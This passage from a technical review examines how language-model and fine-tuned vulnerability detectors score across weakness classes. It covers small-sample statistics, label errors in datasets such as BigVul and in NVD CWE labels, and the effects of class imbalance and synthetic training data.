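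The effects of programming language and vulnerability class are hard to separate, even when one study covers both. In the results from Shu and colleagues, the rankings of languages and classes both reverse when the task changes from judging functions to identifying vulnerable lines. GPT-4o judged functions more accurately in C (76%) and C++ (79%) than in JavaScript (66%). When it had to identify lines, JavaScript had the highest F1 of the seven languages (78%) and C had one of the lowest (55%). The model may have trouble locating memory errors in particular, or vulnerabilities of any class in C. Comparing the same class across languages, such as path traversal in C and in Python, would help distinguish these explanations.

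Artificial code mainly raises scores. Khare and colleagues found average accuracy 10.5% lower on real code, and Wei and colleagues measured 91% for GPT-4o on the artificial Juliet test suite but 53% on real code. The order of the classes seems to change less. Command injection and null pointer dereferences, which usually fit inside one function, were among the easier classes to detect across the datasets that Khare and colleagues used. They list out-of-bounds access among the easier classes when the case is simple and local, and among the harder ones when it involves complex data structures. The complexity of the code and the distance between its relevant parts explain this difference better than the weakness class does.

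Artificial code can also change which model looks best. On the alerts from OWASP's artificial programs, Gemini 2.5 Pro had an F1 of 91.0% and GPT-5 had 81.1%. On the 58 alerts from real projects, Gemini had 37.2% and GPT-5 had 95.5%.

The task has the strongest evidence as an explanation for the differences between classes, since changing it reversed their order for GPT-4o on code from the same collection. The task probably also made injection easier to detect in the OWASP test, where every model received the path from source to sink. That path contains much of what a reviewer needs to identify SQL injection, but less of what a reviewer needs to judge whether a program should have trusted the data.

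### Six samples per class

Many class scores also come from so few samples that the ranking of classes could be due to chance. CASTLE, a benchmark of 250 short handwritten C programs, has six vulnerable and four non-vulnerable programs for each of 25 weakness classes, so one missed flaw lowers a class's recall by about 17 percentage points.

A detector that finds all six flaws in a class could still miss almost half of all such flaws. Its true recall, p, is the share it would find in an unlimited supply of similar programs, and its chance of finding six out of six is p⁶. If p is 0.54, that chance is 0.025, or one in forty. A 95% interval conventionally leaves 2.5% on each side, so the exact interval for six out of six runs from 54% to 100%. For 100 out of 100, the lower limit would be 96%.

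Lassoued, Mbarek and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to find flaws in C code, and *VulnScout-C* reports its CASTLE results by class. On average, the model found and correctly classified 80% of the flaws. The table shows how many of the 25 classes had each score, and how many would be expected to have it by chance if the model's true recall were 80% in every class.

| Flaws found | Exact 95% interval for true recall | Classes with this score | Expected by chance |
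|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 6 | 54–100% | 9 | 6.6 |
| 5 of 6 | 36–99.6% | 8 | 9.8 |
| 4 of 6 | 22–96% | 4 | 6.1 |
| 3 of 6 | 12–88% | 2 | 2.0 |
| 2 of 6 | 4–78% | 2 | 0.4 |

Scores for these classes range from 100% down to 33%, but a detector equally good at every class would produce most of that spread by chance. Only the two lowest classes, uncontrolled recursion (CWE-674) and infinite loops (CWE-835), suggest a real weakness. Even so, if one of these and a class with a perfect score were equally easy, the probability of a gap this large would be 6% by an exact test. Picking the extremes out of 25 classes makes such a gap more likely.

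The overall score is more reliable than the class scores. The model flagged 129 of the 150 vulnerable programs, or 86%, with an interval of roughly 79% to 91%. This score is still biased upward, because Lassoued and colleagues chose the final version of the model by its CASTLE score. They report only totals for general models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1.

A test needs about 80 vulnerable samples in each of the two classes to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 80% and 60% recall. Smaller samples can still reveal large effects. For path traversal, GPT-4o's interval is 0–12% without examples and 16–52% with them, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. These calculations assume that the samples are independent, but several functions from one fix often contain the same mistake, and a model tends to get all of them right or all of them wrong. In that case,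 the real uncertainty is larger than calculated.

### Finding a flaw and naming its class

A class score can also measure two different abilities: noticing that code is unsafe and identifying which weakness it contains. *Can Open Large Language Models Catch Vulnerabilities?* (Lopes, Gasiba and colleagues, 2025) measured both. It tested Llama 3, Codestral and DeepSeek R1 on real C and C++ code, with 100 vulnerable samples from each of eight weakness classes and 100 sound samples. The models had to choose one of the eight classes or answer that the code had no vulnerability.

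| Model | Vulnerable samples flagged | Sound samples flagged | Vulnerable samples given the right class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (70 billion parameters) | 97.4% | 75% | 16.0% |
| Codestral | 83.2% | 58% | 16.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 84.9% | 72% | 16.2% |

The models named the right class only slightly more often than the 12.5% expected from flagging every sample and picking a class at random. Llama 3 flagged every sample of CWE-119, the general entry for memory buffer errors, but it also flagged three out of four samples with no vulnerability.

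The two ways of scoring can give opposite results for the same class. None of the models named out-of-bounds writes, so that class scores zero for naming. Yet Llama 3 left only about 21 of the 800 vulnerable samples unflagged, so it must have flagged at least 79 of the 100 with an out-of-bounds write. It labelled most samples CWE-119 or improper input validation (CWE-20) regardless of the flaw. Lopes and colleagues suggest that it may have been influenced by how near these two entries are to the start of the list.

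Strict scoring makes the result look somewhat worse than it is, because out-of-bounds reads and writes are both narrower entries under CWE-119, and CASTLE's own score counts a broader or narrower entry as a match. But overlapping labels can't explain why a model gives the same two answers for use after free, integer overflow and leaked information.

A wrong class name matters less when a reviewer reads the flagged code than when a program sorts findings by class. Wrong names also distort comparisons between classes. A model that labels most vulnerabilities "CWE-119" will have high recall on CWE-119 and low recall on related classes, even if it flags vulnerable code in all of them equally often.

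### Other differences between the classes

It's hard to tell what causes even a large, well-measured gap between classes, because they differ in more than the kind of flaw. Memory-safety samples come mostly from C and C++, often from large projects such as Linux, while cross-site scripting samples come from web applications. The samples also differ in length, in how often the recorded flaw is the right one, and in how broad the CWE entry is.

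The project a vulnerability comes from can by itself make a large difference to the detection rate. Lu and Lagaisse also tested LineVul, an older and much smaller detector. After training on the dataset BigVul, it flagged a vulnerable function in 76% of the Chromium vulnerabilities and in none of those from Linux. If one weakness class came mainly from Chromium and another mainly from Linux, LineVul would appear to detect the first well and the second not at all, regardless of the kind of flaw.

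Lopes and colleagues used one set of 100 sound samples for all eight classes, so their test can't show whether a model raises more false alarms on code that resembles a particular class. High recall on buffer errors may mean that the model recognizes them, or that it flags any code that handles buffers. Testing it on sound samples matched to each class, such as the fixed versions of vulnerable code, would show which.

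Researchers also filter their data in ways that affect some classes more than others. Shu and colleagues removed functions longer than 512 tokens (the short units of text that models process), and Khare and colleagues skipped artificial test cases that span several files. Both filters probably remove more of the flaws whose relevant lines are far apart. For the line task, Shu and colleagues also had to drop about 2,000 of their 10,133 vulnerable functions because the fix only added code, so there was no faulty line to identify. Developers often fix a missing check by only adding code, so the 58% for missing or faulty protection mainly describes cases where existing code needed correcting.

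## Audits of labels in vulnerability data

A model's score for each vulnerability class on real code also depends on the labels researchers use to check its answers, and those labels contain two kinds of error. Datasets list some functions as vulnerable although they contain no flaw. They also assign some real flaws to the wrong weakness class, so those flaws count toward the wrong class's score.

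*VulValidate* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) describes a commit in the compression library Zstandard that led to two labeling errors. The commit fixed CVE-2019-11922 and changed four functions. Three of the changes only added debugging messages, but the dataset BigVul lists all four functions as vulnerable. The CVE is also labeled as a race condition (CWE-362), but when Zhang and Chen's agent reproduced the flaw, it found a write past the end of a buffer, caused by a missing size check. None of the four functions is therefore a valid example for testing whether a model can detect race conditions.

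Most wrong labels occur because datasets usually count every function changed by a security fix as vulnerable. If a fix adds a parameter to a function, for example, the developers must also change every call to it. They often tidy up unrelated code in the same commit.

Wrong class labels often originate in the CVE record. MITRE asks labelers to name the root cause, but many CVE descriptions only explain what an attacker can achieve. *R+R* (2025), which examines data for automated repair, identifies two other sources of error. A function that a commit changed for an unrelated reason can receive the class of the flaw the commit fixed, and two datasets can label the same CVE differently because the NVD revised its label between their collection dates.

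### An audit of 15,556 class labels

*How Reliable Are NVD CWE Labels?* (Nong, Du and colleagues, August 2026) audits 15,556 CVEs from 2017 to 2026, all in open-source projects with a public fix. The audit tool, CWEAgent, works out a class from the evidence, then compares it with the NVD's label.

CWEAgent relies on MITRE's catalogue because a classifier trained on NVD labels would have learned the errors that the audit was meant to find. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a description of each of the 842 entries that MITRE allows as labels. Each description has eight fields, including the root cause, the conditions that trigger the weakness, the security property it violates, and similar weaknesses it could be confused with.

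For each CVE, an agent running GPT-5.4-mini reads the description, advisory, fix and code, and fills in the same eight fields. A second agent uses those fields to shortlist catalogue entries and scores each entry against the evidence. If no entry clearly fits, it requests more evidence, for up to three rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judges whether the NVD's label is an exact match, a defensible alternative or inconsistent with the evidence, or whether CWEAgent made the mistake.

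The researchers validated the classifier on 100 CVEs whose NVD labels two members of the team considered clearly right. CWEAgent gave the same label for 85 and a defensible one for another 7, while GPT-5.4-mini with a single prompt matched 46. In a separate test of 100 judgments, Sonnet was right in 90. It caught 42 of 50 labels known to be wrong and wrongly rejected one acceptable label.

| Judgment on the NVD label | CVEs | Share |
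|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 7,732 | 49.70% |
| Defensible, because the two entries overlap | 3,890 | 25.01% |
| Defensible under another reading of the flaw | 990 | 6.36% |
| Contradicted by the evidence | 564 | 3.63% |
| Correct, and CWEAgent was wrong | 2,380 | 15.30% |

The two defensible groups make up 31.37% of the sample, so by the audit's judgments, more than 96% of the NVD's labels are correct or defensible, even though only half match CWEAgent's exactly. An exact match was impossible for 2,536 of the CVEs because they carry a broad entry, such as improper input validation, that MITRE discourages or prohibits as a label and that CWEAgent never chooses. CWEAgent's error rate of 15.30% is nearly twice the 8% in its validation test, probably because that test contained only clear cases.

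Two of the researchers then reviewed the 564 contradicted labels by hand and confirmed 434 as wrong, or 2.8% of the sample. The true number is probably higher, because Sonnet missed 8 of the 50 wrong labels in its own test and the researchers did not review all the labels it accepted.

### How the wrong labels arise

Nong and colleagues sorted the 434 confirmed errors into six patterns, except for 3.9% that concern files and paths. The published percentages add up to slightly more than 100%.

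| Pattern | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence instead of root cause | 23.1% | Reuse of a nonce, labeled as information exposure (CVE-2026-26014) |
| Wrong entry within the right family | 21.3% | An out-of-bounds read in the text editor Vim, labeled as a write (CVE-2022-1160) |
| Wrong interpreter for an injection | 19.5% | Input run as Python code, labeled as database query injection (CVE-2026-28211) |
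| Wrong kind of access control | 15.3% | Accounts linked by email address alone, labeled as missing authentication (CVE-2024-25618) |
| Discouraged entry from the wrong branch of the catalogue | 10.3% | Missing input validation, labeled as a business logic error (CVE-2023-0565) |
| Extra class without support | 7.8% | Cross-site scripting, also labeled as command injection (CVE-2024-25639) |

CVE-2026-26014 shows how a label can name a vulnerability's consequence instead of its cause. The program encrypted messages with AES-GCM, which needs a different number, called a nonce, for every message encrypted with the same key. The program picked its nonces at random, so one could repeat. An attacker who sees a repeat can recover the key that authenticates messages and forge new ones.

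The root cause is nonce reuse, which has its own entry, CWE-323, but the NVD labels the vulnerability CWE-200, exposure of sensitive information, which describes what happens to the key afterward. A model that correctly reports nonce reuse would get no credit under strict class scoring. A test set built from NVD labels would also count this flaw as information exposure rather than as a cryptographic flaw.

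A simple correction rule wouldn't repair many of these labels. The 434 errors involve 384 different pairs of wrong and right classes, and the only pair that stands out is an out-of-bounds read labeled as a write. In 80.5% of the errors, the correct class belongs to a different family.

### Class labels by weakness family

The audit groups CVEs by the NVD's label, using categories from MITRE's catalogue. The table shows nine of its 19 larger categories.

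| Family | CVEs | Exact match | Defensible | Contradicted | CWEAgent wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injection and similar flaws | 3,689 | 81.9% | 9.5% | 2.1% | 6.3% |
| Pointer issues | 459 | 78.0% | 10.5% | 2.6% | 8.9% |
| File handling | 878 | 69.6% | 19.7% | 2.5% | 8.1% |
| Memory buffer errors | 1,160 | 58.4% | 32.2% | 3.6% | 5.8% |
| Resource management | 593 | 53.8% | 27.0% | 4.9% | 14.3% |
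| Business logic | 432 | 35.0% | 30.3% | 4.2% | 30.6% |
| Cryptography | 157 | 32.5% | 47.8% | 2.5% | 17.2% |
| Authentication | 266 | 26.3% | 41.4% | 4.5% | 27.1% |
| Authorization | 201 | 18.4% | 27.4% | 3.0% | 51.2% |

The evidence contradicts between 2% and 6% of the labels in each of the 19 categories, so labels that are outright wrong about the class can explain little of a large gap between families. The rate varies more between individual classes, with 11.9% of labels contradicted for heap-based buffer overflow (CWE-122) but only 1.5% for cross-site scripting.

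Imprecise labels matter more, at least in tests that require the exact class. If we exclude CWEAgent's wrong answers, the rest match the NVD's label for 87% of injection flaws and 62% of memory buffer errors. A detector that named the flaws equally well in both families would therefore appear 25 percentage points better at injection. Accepting broader or narrower classes as correct, as the CASTLE benchmark does, should remove much of this gap, and a yes-or-no test avoids it.

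The authorization figures are the least informative about the NVD, because CWEAgent was wrong about half of those CVEs. For missing authorization (CWE-862), which the audit reports separately, 47.0% of labels matched exactly, 2.2% were contradicted, and CWEAgent was wrong in 35.3% of cases. Even with access to the advisory and the fix, CWEAgent often failed to identify which protection was missing or faulty.

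Other apparent differences in label quality are mostly due to the mix of vulnerability classes. For example, PHP projects have 66% exact matches and Rust projects 32%, but Nong and colleagues found that label quality for a given class is similar across languages.

### Sound functions labeled as vulnerable

Reviews of vulnerability data often state that 20% to 71% of the labels are wrong. The range comes from *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* (Croft, Babar and Kholoosi, 2023), which examined 70 functions labeled as vulnerable from each of several datasets. The paper rejected 20% of the labels in Devign, 45.7% in BigVul and 71.4% in D2A, but none in Juliet, whose flaws were written deliberately.

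D2A's 71% label error rate is a poor guide to datasets built from CVE records, because D2A takes its labels from scanner warnings that disappeared after a bug fix. Over 97% of those warnings belong to the scanner's least reliable category. Even so, later audits found error rates well above 50% in Devign and BigVul.

*DiverseVul* (2023), which introduced the dataset of the same name, also checked samples from that dataset and three older ones. Ding and colleagues applied the same method to Devign in 2024. Risse and colleagues examined 300 functions, 100 each from Devign, BigVul and DiverseVul.

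| Audit | Devign | BigVul | DiverseVul |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croft and colleagues | 20% wrong | 46% wrong | Not checked |
| *DiverseVul* | Not checked | 75% wrong | 40% wrong |
| Ding and colleagues | 76% wrong | Not checked | Not checked |
| Risse and colleagues | 50% wrong, 3% undecided | 61% wrong | 35% wrong |

The audits disagree partly because their samples are small and partly because they define a correct label differently. Croft and colleagues accepted a label if the change to the function was relevant to the reported flaw, and they gave ambiguous cases the benefit of the doubt, so they may have accepted functions that only call the vulnerable one. Risse and colleagues accepted only the function that contains the flaw. The other two audits also rejected functions that contain only part of a flaw, so some of the labels they counted as wrong mark code that does contribute to a vulnerability.

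The causes of wrong labels vary by dataset. Devign searched commit messages for security-related words. Of the 50 wrong labels that Risse and colleagues found in it, 27 came from commits wrongly identified as security fixes. In DiverseVul, only 1 of the 35 wrong labels had this cause, while 23 came from functions that the developers had to adjust because of the real fix.

Label errors also vary by project. Chromium supplies 36% of BigVul's vulnerable functions, and Croft and colleagues found that BigVul links most of Chromium's vulnerability reports to the wrong code changes. Since projects differ in the flaws they contain, such errors probably affect some weakness classes more than others, but none of these audits reports wrong labels by class.

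A label of "sound" can also be wrong. *Data Preparation for Software Vulnerability Prediction* (2021) notes that the label usually means only that nobody has reported a flaw. Croft and colleagues found functions in BigVul that were labeled sound even though they contained vulnerabilities that were reported later. An evaluation that uses these labels counts a correct detection of such a flaw as a false alarm. This may happen more often with missing authorization than with buffer overflows, because missing authorization doesn't cause a crash that would alert someone to the flaw.

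### Cleaner datasets

Newer datasets no longer label every function changed by a fix as vulnerable. PrimeVul, from Ding and colleagues, labels a function vulnerable if it is the only one the fix changed or if the NVD's description points to it. In samples of 50, the first rule was correct for 86% of functions and the second for 92%. *CleanVul* (2024) uses a language model to separate the repair from other changes and reports 90.6% correct labels across 8,198 functions.

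Such filters can change which flaws remain. A rule that favors fixes to a single function will tend to exclude flaws that span several functions. Ding and colleagues mention race conditions, denial of service and command injection as common examples of such flaws.

In October 2026, Zhang and Chen tried to trigger the flaw in all 35,849 functions labeled as vulnerable in BigVul, PrimeVul and DiverseVul. An agent running Claude Opus 5 rebuilt the old program or the relevant part of it, searched for an input that exposed the flaw, and ran the same input on the repaired version. To call a function sound after a failed search, the agent had to show that its test had run the disputed code and that its oracle could have detected the flaw, and explain why the source code ruled the flaw out. The work cost about $60,000.

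| Dataset | Flaw confirmed | Relabeled as sound | Undecided or not tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 40.5% | 43.4% | 16.1% |
| DiverseVul | 55.7% | 10.6% | 33.7% |
| PrimeVul | 92.2% | 1.5% | 6.3% |

Zhang and Chen reviewed 581 of these decisions without seeing the agent's answers. In each dataset, they agreed with at least 90% of the sampled confirmations and 92% of the corrections. The agent also agreed with Risse and colleagues on 71 of 92 BigVul functions (77%), about the same rate at which Risse's team agreed with Croft's.

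PrimeVul's labels for whether code is vulnerable are much more accurate than BigVul's, but a correct label doesn't guarantee the right weakness class. The confirmed flaw may not be the one in the CVE record, as the buffer overflow in Zstandard shows.

### How wrong verdicts create a false gap

Suppose a detector finds a share r of the real flaws in a class, and a share e of the samples labeled as vulnerable are in fact sound. If the detector flags a share f of those sound samples, the test will report

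measured recall = (1 − e)r + ef

If a share e of the code samples labeled vulnerable are actually sound, and a detector flags a fraction r of vulnerable samples and a fraction f of sound ones, its measured recall is (1 − e)r + ef. The first term counts real flaws that the detector found. The second counts sound code that it flagged and the test counts as correct. The sum equals r − e(r − f), so measured recall falls further below r as the share of wrong labels grows and as the detector gets better at telling sound code from vulnerable code.

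A detector could have the same true recall, r = 0.9, and false positive rate, f = 0.1, on two classes. If 5% of the labels in the first class are wrong, its measured recall there is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 86%. If 50% of the labels in the second class are wrong, its measured recall there is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 50%. Measured recall then differs by 36 percentage points, even though true recall is the same for both classes.

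This example assumes that the detector rarely flags the mislabeled functions. But those functions come from security fixes and often resemble the vulnerable code next to them, so f may be much higher for them than for ordinary sound code. In the table, r stays at 0.9.

| Share of wrong labels | f = 0.1 | f = 0.6 | f = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 86% | 88.5% | 90% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| False gap | 36 points | 13.5 points | None |

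The last column is the most realistic for detectors fine-tuned on the same faulty labels. Croft and colleagues trained LineVul on BigVul and tested it on the functions they had checked by hand. About half of the functions it flagged were not vulnerable, roughly the same share as in the whole sample, so it flagged vulnerable and non-vulnerable functions at similar rates. Correcting the labels lowered its precision but did not significantly change its recall.

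Zhang and Chen found the same pattern on a larger scale. With their corrected BigVul labels, LineVul's precision fell from 90.7% to 46.7%, while its recall barely changed, from 80.9% to 81.6%. Label errors are therefore more likely to create false gaps in recall for prompted models, which have not been fine-tuned to flag whatever code a security fix changed.

By the same formula, with r = 0.9 and f = 0.1, label noise can create a false gap of 36 points between two classes only if their error rates differ by 45 points. Differences that large exist between datasets, such as BigVul and PrimeVul, so comparing one class's score on BigVul with another's on PrimeVul could be badly misleading. They are much less likely between classes within PrimeVul. Even if all the labels that Zhang and Chen could not confirm were wrong, average recall would drop by only about 6 points, though a small class could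 lose more.

Measuring the effect on a particular gap would require scoring one detector on each class with both the original and corrected labels. Zhang and Chen's data makes this possible for C and C++, but they report the rescored results only as totals. The comparison would also need to account for the functions they left undecided. Flaws without a good oracle are harder to confirm by running code, so excluding those functions may remove more samples from some classes than others.

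## Training experiments on rare and common classes

Papers often use "class imbalance" for two kinds of imbalance in training data, both of which can occur even if every label is correct. The first is between sound and vulnerable functions, and most datasets contain far more sound ones. The second, which is class imbalance in the narrower sense, occurs when a few weakness classes supply most of the vulnerable examples. Only the second could directly explain why a detector finds some kinds of flaw better than others.

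The CleanVul dataset is evenly split between vulnerable and non-vulnerable functions, according to Kaniewski and colleagues. But Li, Bui and colleagues (2025) report in *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* that its most common weakness class has 155 times as many examples as its rarest.

### How imbalance biases training

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its average loss, a measure of how far its answers are from the labels. If 95% of the examples are sound code, those examples dominate the average.

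If 5% of its training examples are vulnerable, a well-trained model in effect starts from odds of 1 to 19 that a function is vulnerable, then adjusts them based on the code. If it flags only functions that are more likely vulnerable than not, it needs a cue more than 19 times as common in vulnerable code as in sound code. It misses vulnerable functions with weaker cues, which lowers recall.

Class imbalance has a similar effect on a model that must name the type of weakness. If buffer overflows outnumber hard-coded credentials 40 to 1 in the training data, the model will tend to call an ambiguous sample a buffer overflow. A detector that just labels code vulnerable or safe may learn only the cues that mark the common classes.

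Researchers usually respond by resampling or weighting. Oversampling repeats examples from the smaller group, and undersampling discards examples from the larger one. Weighting keeps every example but multiplies its loss by a factor that depends on its group. The usual weight for group c is

N / (K × n_c)

where N is the number of examples, K is the number of groups and n_c is the number of examples in group c. Every group then has the same total weight.

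Suppose a training set has 9,500 sound functions and 500 vulnerable ones: 400 buffer overflows, 90 SQL injections and 10 hard-coded credentials. Weighting by verdict uses two classes (K = 2), so each sound function gets a weight of 10,000 / (2 × 9,500) = 0.53 and each vulnerable one gets 10,000 / (2 × 500) = 10. A further step can apply the same formula to the three weakness classes. The table shows each group's share of the total weight.

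| Group | Functions | No weighting | Weighted by verdict | Weighted by verdict and class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 9,500 | 95% | 50% | 50% |
| Buffer overflow | 400 | 4% | 40% | 16.7% |
| SQL injection | 90 | 0.9% | 9% | 16.7% |
| Hard-coded credentials | 10 | 0.1% | 1% | 16.7% |

Weighting examples by verdict (vulnerable or sound) doesn't correct the imbalance between vulnerability classes, since buffer overflows still have 40 times the total weight of hard-coded credentials. Weighting by class corrects it, but each of the ten credentials examples then counts as much as 317 sound functions. If one of the ten has a wrong label or an unusual variable name, the model will learn that too.

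These methods don't add any information about the rare group. Weighting by verdict mostly makes the model more likely to flag code as vulnerable, which increases both recall and false alarms.

### Vulnerable against sound code

In *An Empirical Study of the Imbalance Issue in Software Vulnerability Detection*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two small models, CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, on nine sets of C functions and tried seven remedies for imbalance. The study appeared in February 2026, but its web citations list access dates in August 2023, so the experiments are probably about three years old.

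The most imbalanced dataset comes from the telephone software Asterisk, with 17,070 sound functions and 56 vulnerable ones. GraphCodeBERT recognized all the sound functions in the test set but only 44.44% of the vulnerable ones, and its accuracy was still 99.8%. The reported losses imply that the model found four of the nine vulnerable functions in the test set, so the exact 95% confidence interval for its recall runs from 14% to 79%.

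One of the seven remedies, mean false error loss, averages the loss on sound and vulnerable code separately and adds the two averages. This is the same as weighting by N / (K × n_c), apart from a constant factor. The table shows GraphCodeBERT's results with and without this remedy. The numbers of vulnerable test functions again follow from the reported losses.

| Dataset | Sound functions per vulnerable one | Vulnerable functions tested | Recall | Precision | Recall, weighted | Precision, weighted |
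|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterisk | 305 | 9 | 44% | 100% | 56% | 38% |
| Pidgin | 297 | 5 | 60% | 100% | 80% | 50% |
| VLC | 142 | 7 | 57% | 100% | 86% | 75% |
| FFmpeg (labeled from CVEs) | 26 | 33 | 52% | 71% | 85% | 28% |
| LibPNG | 13 | 8 | 63% | 100% | 75% | 67% |
| LibTIFF | 8 | 15 | 33% | 100% | 67% | 56% |
| QEMU (Devign) | 1.3 | About 1,120 | 53% | 61% | 64% | 57% |
| QEMU and FFmpeg (Devign) | 1.2 | About 1,250 | 58% | 60% | 61% | 60% |
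| FFmpeg (Devign) | 0.96 | About 750 | 75% | 56% | 52% | 59% |

On the heavily imbalanced sets, the unweighted model seldom raises a false alarm but misses many flaws, much as expected from the odds. Weighting raises recall but lowers precision. On Asterisk, the weighted model found one more flaw but raised eight more false alarms.

However, recall doesn't consistently fall as datasets become more imbalanced. GraphCodeBERT found a smaller share of the flaws in LibTIFF than in Asterisk, although vulnerable functions are about 40 times more common in LibTIFF. CodeBERT's lowest recall, 32%, was on the combined Devign data, which has nearly equal numbers of vulnerable and non-vulnerable functions. Devign also has some of the worst labels of any popular dataset. Guo and colleagues conclude that imbalance is at the core of the varying results, but their figures support the weaker claim that imbalance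 makes a detector less likely to flag code as vulnerable, while something else accounts for much of the variation.

The last row of the table shows how noisy these results are. FFmpeg's Devign data was already balanced, so weighting should have changed almost nothing, yet GraphCodeBERT's recall fell from 75% to 52% and CodeBERT's from 62% to 31%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so differences of 20 points or more may reflect chance in training rather than the remedy.

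The other remedies had mixed results. Undersampling did worst, because balancing Asterisk's training data this way left fewer than 100 functions, and both models then found none of the nine flaws. Focal loss reduces the loss most on examples the model already gets right. An example keeps 1% of its loss if the model gives the correct answer a 90% chance, and 64% if it gives it a 20% chance. Focal loss often gave the highest precision, but it lowered GraphCodeBERT's recall on QEMU to 15%. Oversampling most often had the best F1. In theory, lowering the alarm threshold should work much like weighting, but with thresholds picked on validation data, CodeBERT made no correct detections on four of the nine datasets.

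Oversampling, a weighted loss and a moved threshold each failed to make CodeBERT detect a vulnerable function from Pidgin, a messaging program. The function belongs to an overflow category with no examples in the training or validation data, and repeating other vulnerable functions can't teach a model a kind of flaw that none of them contains. But the five categories that CodeBERT kept missing in LibTIFF all had training examples, so a lack of examples isn't the only cause.

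### Examples per weakness class

Real vulnerability data has a long tail of weakness classes with few examples. CVEfixes covers 272 classes, but Kaniewski and colleagues found few examples of most of them. They saw a similar pattern in DiverseVul, which covers 150. VulGate, a newer dataset introduced in *Data and Context Matter*, covers 180 classes compared with BigVul's 91, but covering more classes doesn't ensure enough examples of each.

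In the six datasets that Li and colleagues examined, the five to ten most common classes typically make up 55% to 80% of the samples. Which classes are common depends on where the code came from. Memory-safety weaknesses dominate BigVul and PrimeVul, whereas CleanVul and SafeCoder contain mostly web flaws such as cross-site scripting and SQL injection. SQL injection is also common in CVEfixes. The classes that are rare in training therefore differ between a model trained on BigVul and one trained on CleanVul.

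Merging datasets still leaves some classes with few examples. Li and colleagues combined seven datasets and looked at the 25 weakness classes that MITRE ranked as most dangerous in 2024. The rarest, hard-coded credentials (CWE-798), had only 21 examples. The most common, improper input validation (CWE-20), had 166 times as many, or about 3,500. The datasets also overlap, so merging them adds less than their sizes suggest. For example, about 70% of PrimeVul's samples also appear in DiverseVul.

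A vulnerability class that is rare in these datasets may still be common in software. For example, hard-coded passwords are a common mistake, but they may seldom lead to a CVE with a public fix that a dataset can include.

### A test with equal numbers

Li and colleagues built BenchVul to measure each class on the same number of samples. It has 50 vulnerable functions and their repaired versions for each of the 25 classes. They kept only flaws that a reader can understand from the function alone. Where real examples ran short, they had language models write new ones. Seven researchers checked 275 pairs and accepted 253, or 92%. Half of the samples are not vulnerable, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

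They also built a training set, TitanVul, by cleaning the merged data. One language-model agent examined each code change for evidence of a security fix, a second challenged the first one's reasoning, and a third weighed both and scored the change. This filter, along with removing duplicates and anything in BenchVul, reduced the 304,726 candidate pairs to 38,863.

Li and colleagues then fine-tuned six models of up to 3 billion parameters on each dataset. The table shows the accuracy of UniXcoder, a small code model, on held-out samples from its training dataset and on BenchVul.

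| Training data | Own dataset | BenchVul | BenchVul, C and C++ only | Range across classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 77.6% | 51.9% | 55.2% | 49–61% |
| VulnPatchPairs | 59.5% | 52.3% | 51.7% | 45–61% |
| DiverseVul | 58.8% | 61.9% | 69.7% | 50–71% |
| PrimeVul | 54.9% | 64% | 70.6% | 48–76% |
| CleanVul | 66.5% | 69.5% | 67.4% | Not stated |
| TitanVul | 58.4% | 76.7% | 73.0% | 58–93% |

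The model trained on BigVul fell from 77.6% to 51.9%, little better than guessing. It flagged 91% of the vulnerable functions, but its precision implies that it also flagged about 87% of the repaired ones. Rarity can't explain this failure, because BigVul contains many memory-safety weaknesses in C and C++, yet the model reached only 55.2% on the C and C++ samples, where it flagged almost everything.

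Cleaning the data helped much more than adding to it. UniXcoder scored 76.7% after training on TitanVul, but only 64.7% after training on the larger set of all the public datasets combined, with duplicates removed. Across the other datasets, accuracy on BenchVul tended to rise with the share of valid fixes in the training data. Differences in programming language complicate that comparison, since PrimeVul contains only C and C++ while CleanVul covers five languages. On the C and C++ samples alone, training on PrimeVul gave higher accuracy than training on CleanVul.

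TitanVul's lead is probably partly because it resembles BenchVul, as both collections favor flaws that are clear within one function. UniXcoder did better on BenchVul than on held-out TitanVul samples, so BenchVul is presumably easier. The gain also depends on the model. CodeBERT trained on TitanVul found only 2.4% of BenchVul's vulnerable functions and scored 50.4%.

On the C and C++ samples, UniXcoder found 56% of the flaws after training on TitanVul and 82% after training on PrimeVul. The TitanVul version was more accurate overall because it raised far fewer false alarms, but a user who worries mainly about missed flaws might prefer the PrimeVul version.

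### Adding synthetic examples

Li and colleagues next added 100 synthetic vulnerable samples per class to TitanVul. If TitanVul had the same class counts as the merged data, this would cut the ratio of the most common class to the rarest from 166:1 to about 30:1.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, produced the samples. It generated an idea for an application and a way to attack it, wrote vulnerable code for the application, found and repaired the flaw, and compared the vulnerable and repaired versions. OpenAI's GPT-4o then checked each pair.

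UniXcoder's accuracy on BenchVul rose from 76.7% to 87.4%. Its accuracy on hard-coded credentials rose from 60% to 83%, while its accuracy on code injection (CWE-94), already 96%, barely changed. The 96% figure is above the top of the range in the table, which is a discrepancy in the paper. With 100 test samples per class, the exact 95% confidence intervals for hard-coded credentials are 50–70% before and 74–90% after, so the choice of test samples is unlikely to explain the improvement.

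The result fits the view that a shortage of examples had limited accuracy on the class, but accuracy rose in nearly every class, including those that already had plenty of real examples. Another 100 examples could hardly have made a difference there by relieving a shortage, so the model must have learned something else from the synthetic samples as well.

The samples may have taught the detector to recognize how Claude writes code, because the same process also produced part of the test. Claude was instructed to explain each change in a comment when it repaired a flaw. If those comments stayed in the samples, the detector could distinguish the repaired version from the vulnerable one by the comments alone.

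A revised version of *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, which Li and colleagues presented in April 2026, addresses part of this problem by scoring real and synthetic test samples separately. On the real samples, training on TitanVul gave 88.1% accuracy, and adding the synthetic data raised it to 93.2%. Synthetic examples therefore help with real code, though the gain is about 5 points instead of the earlier 11. The two versions aren't directly comparable, since the new scores on real and synthetic samples are both higher than the old score on the whole test.

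### Rarity and difficulty

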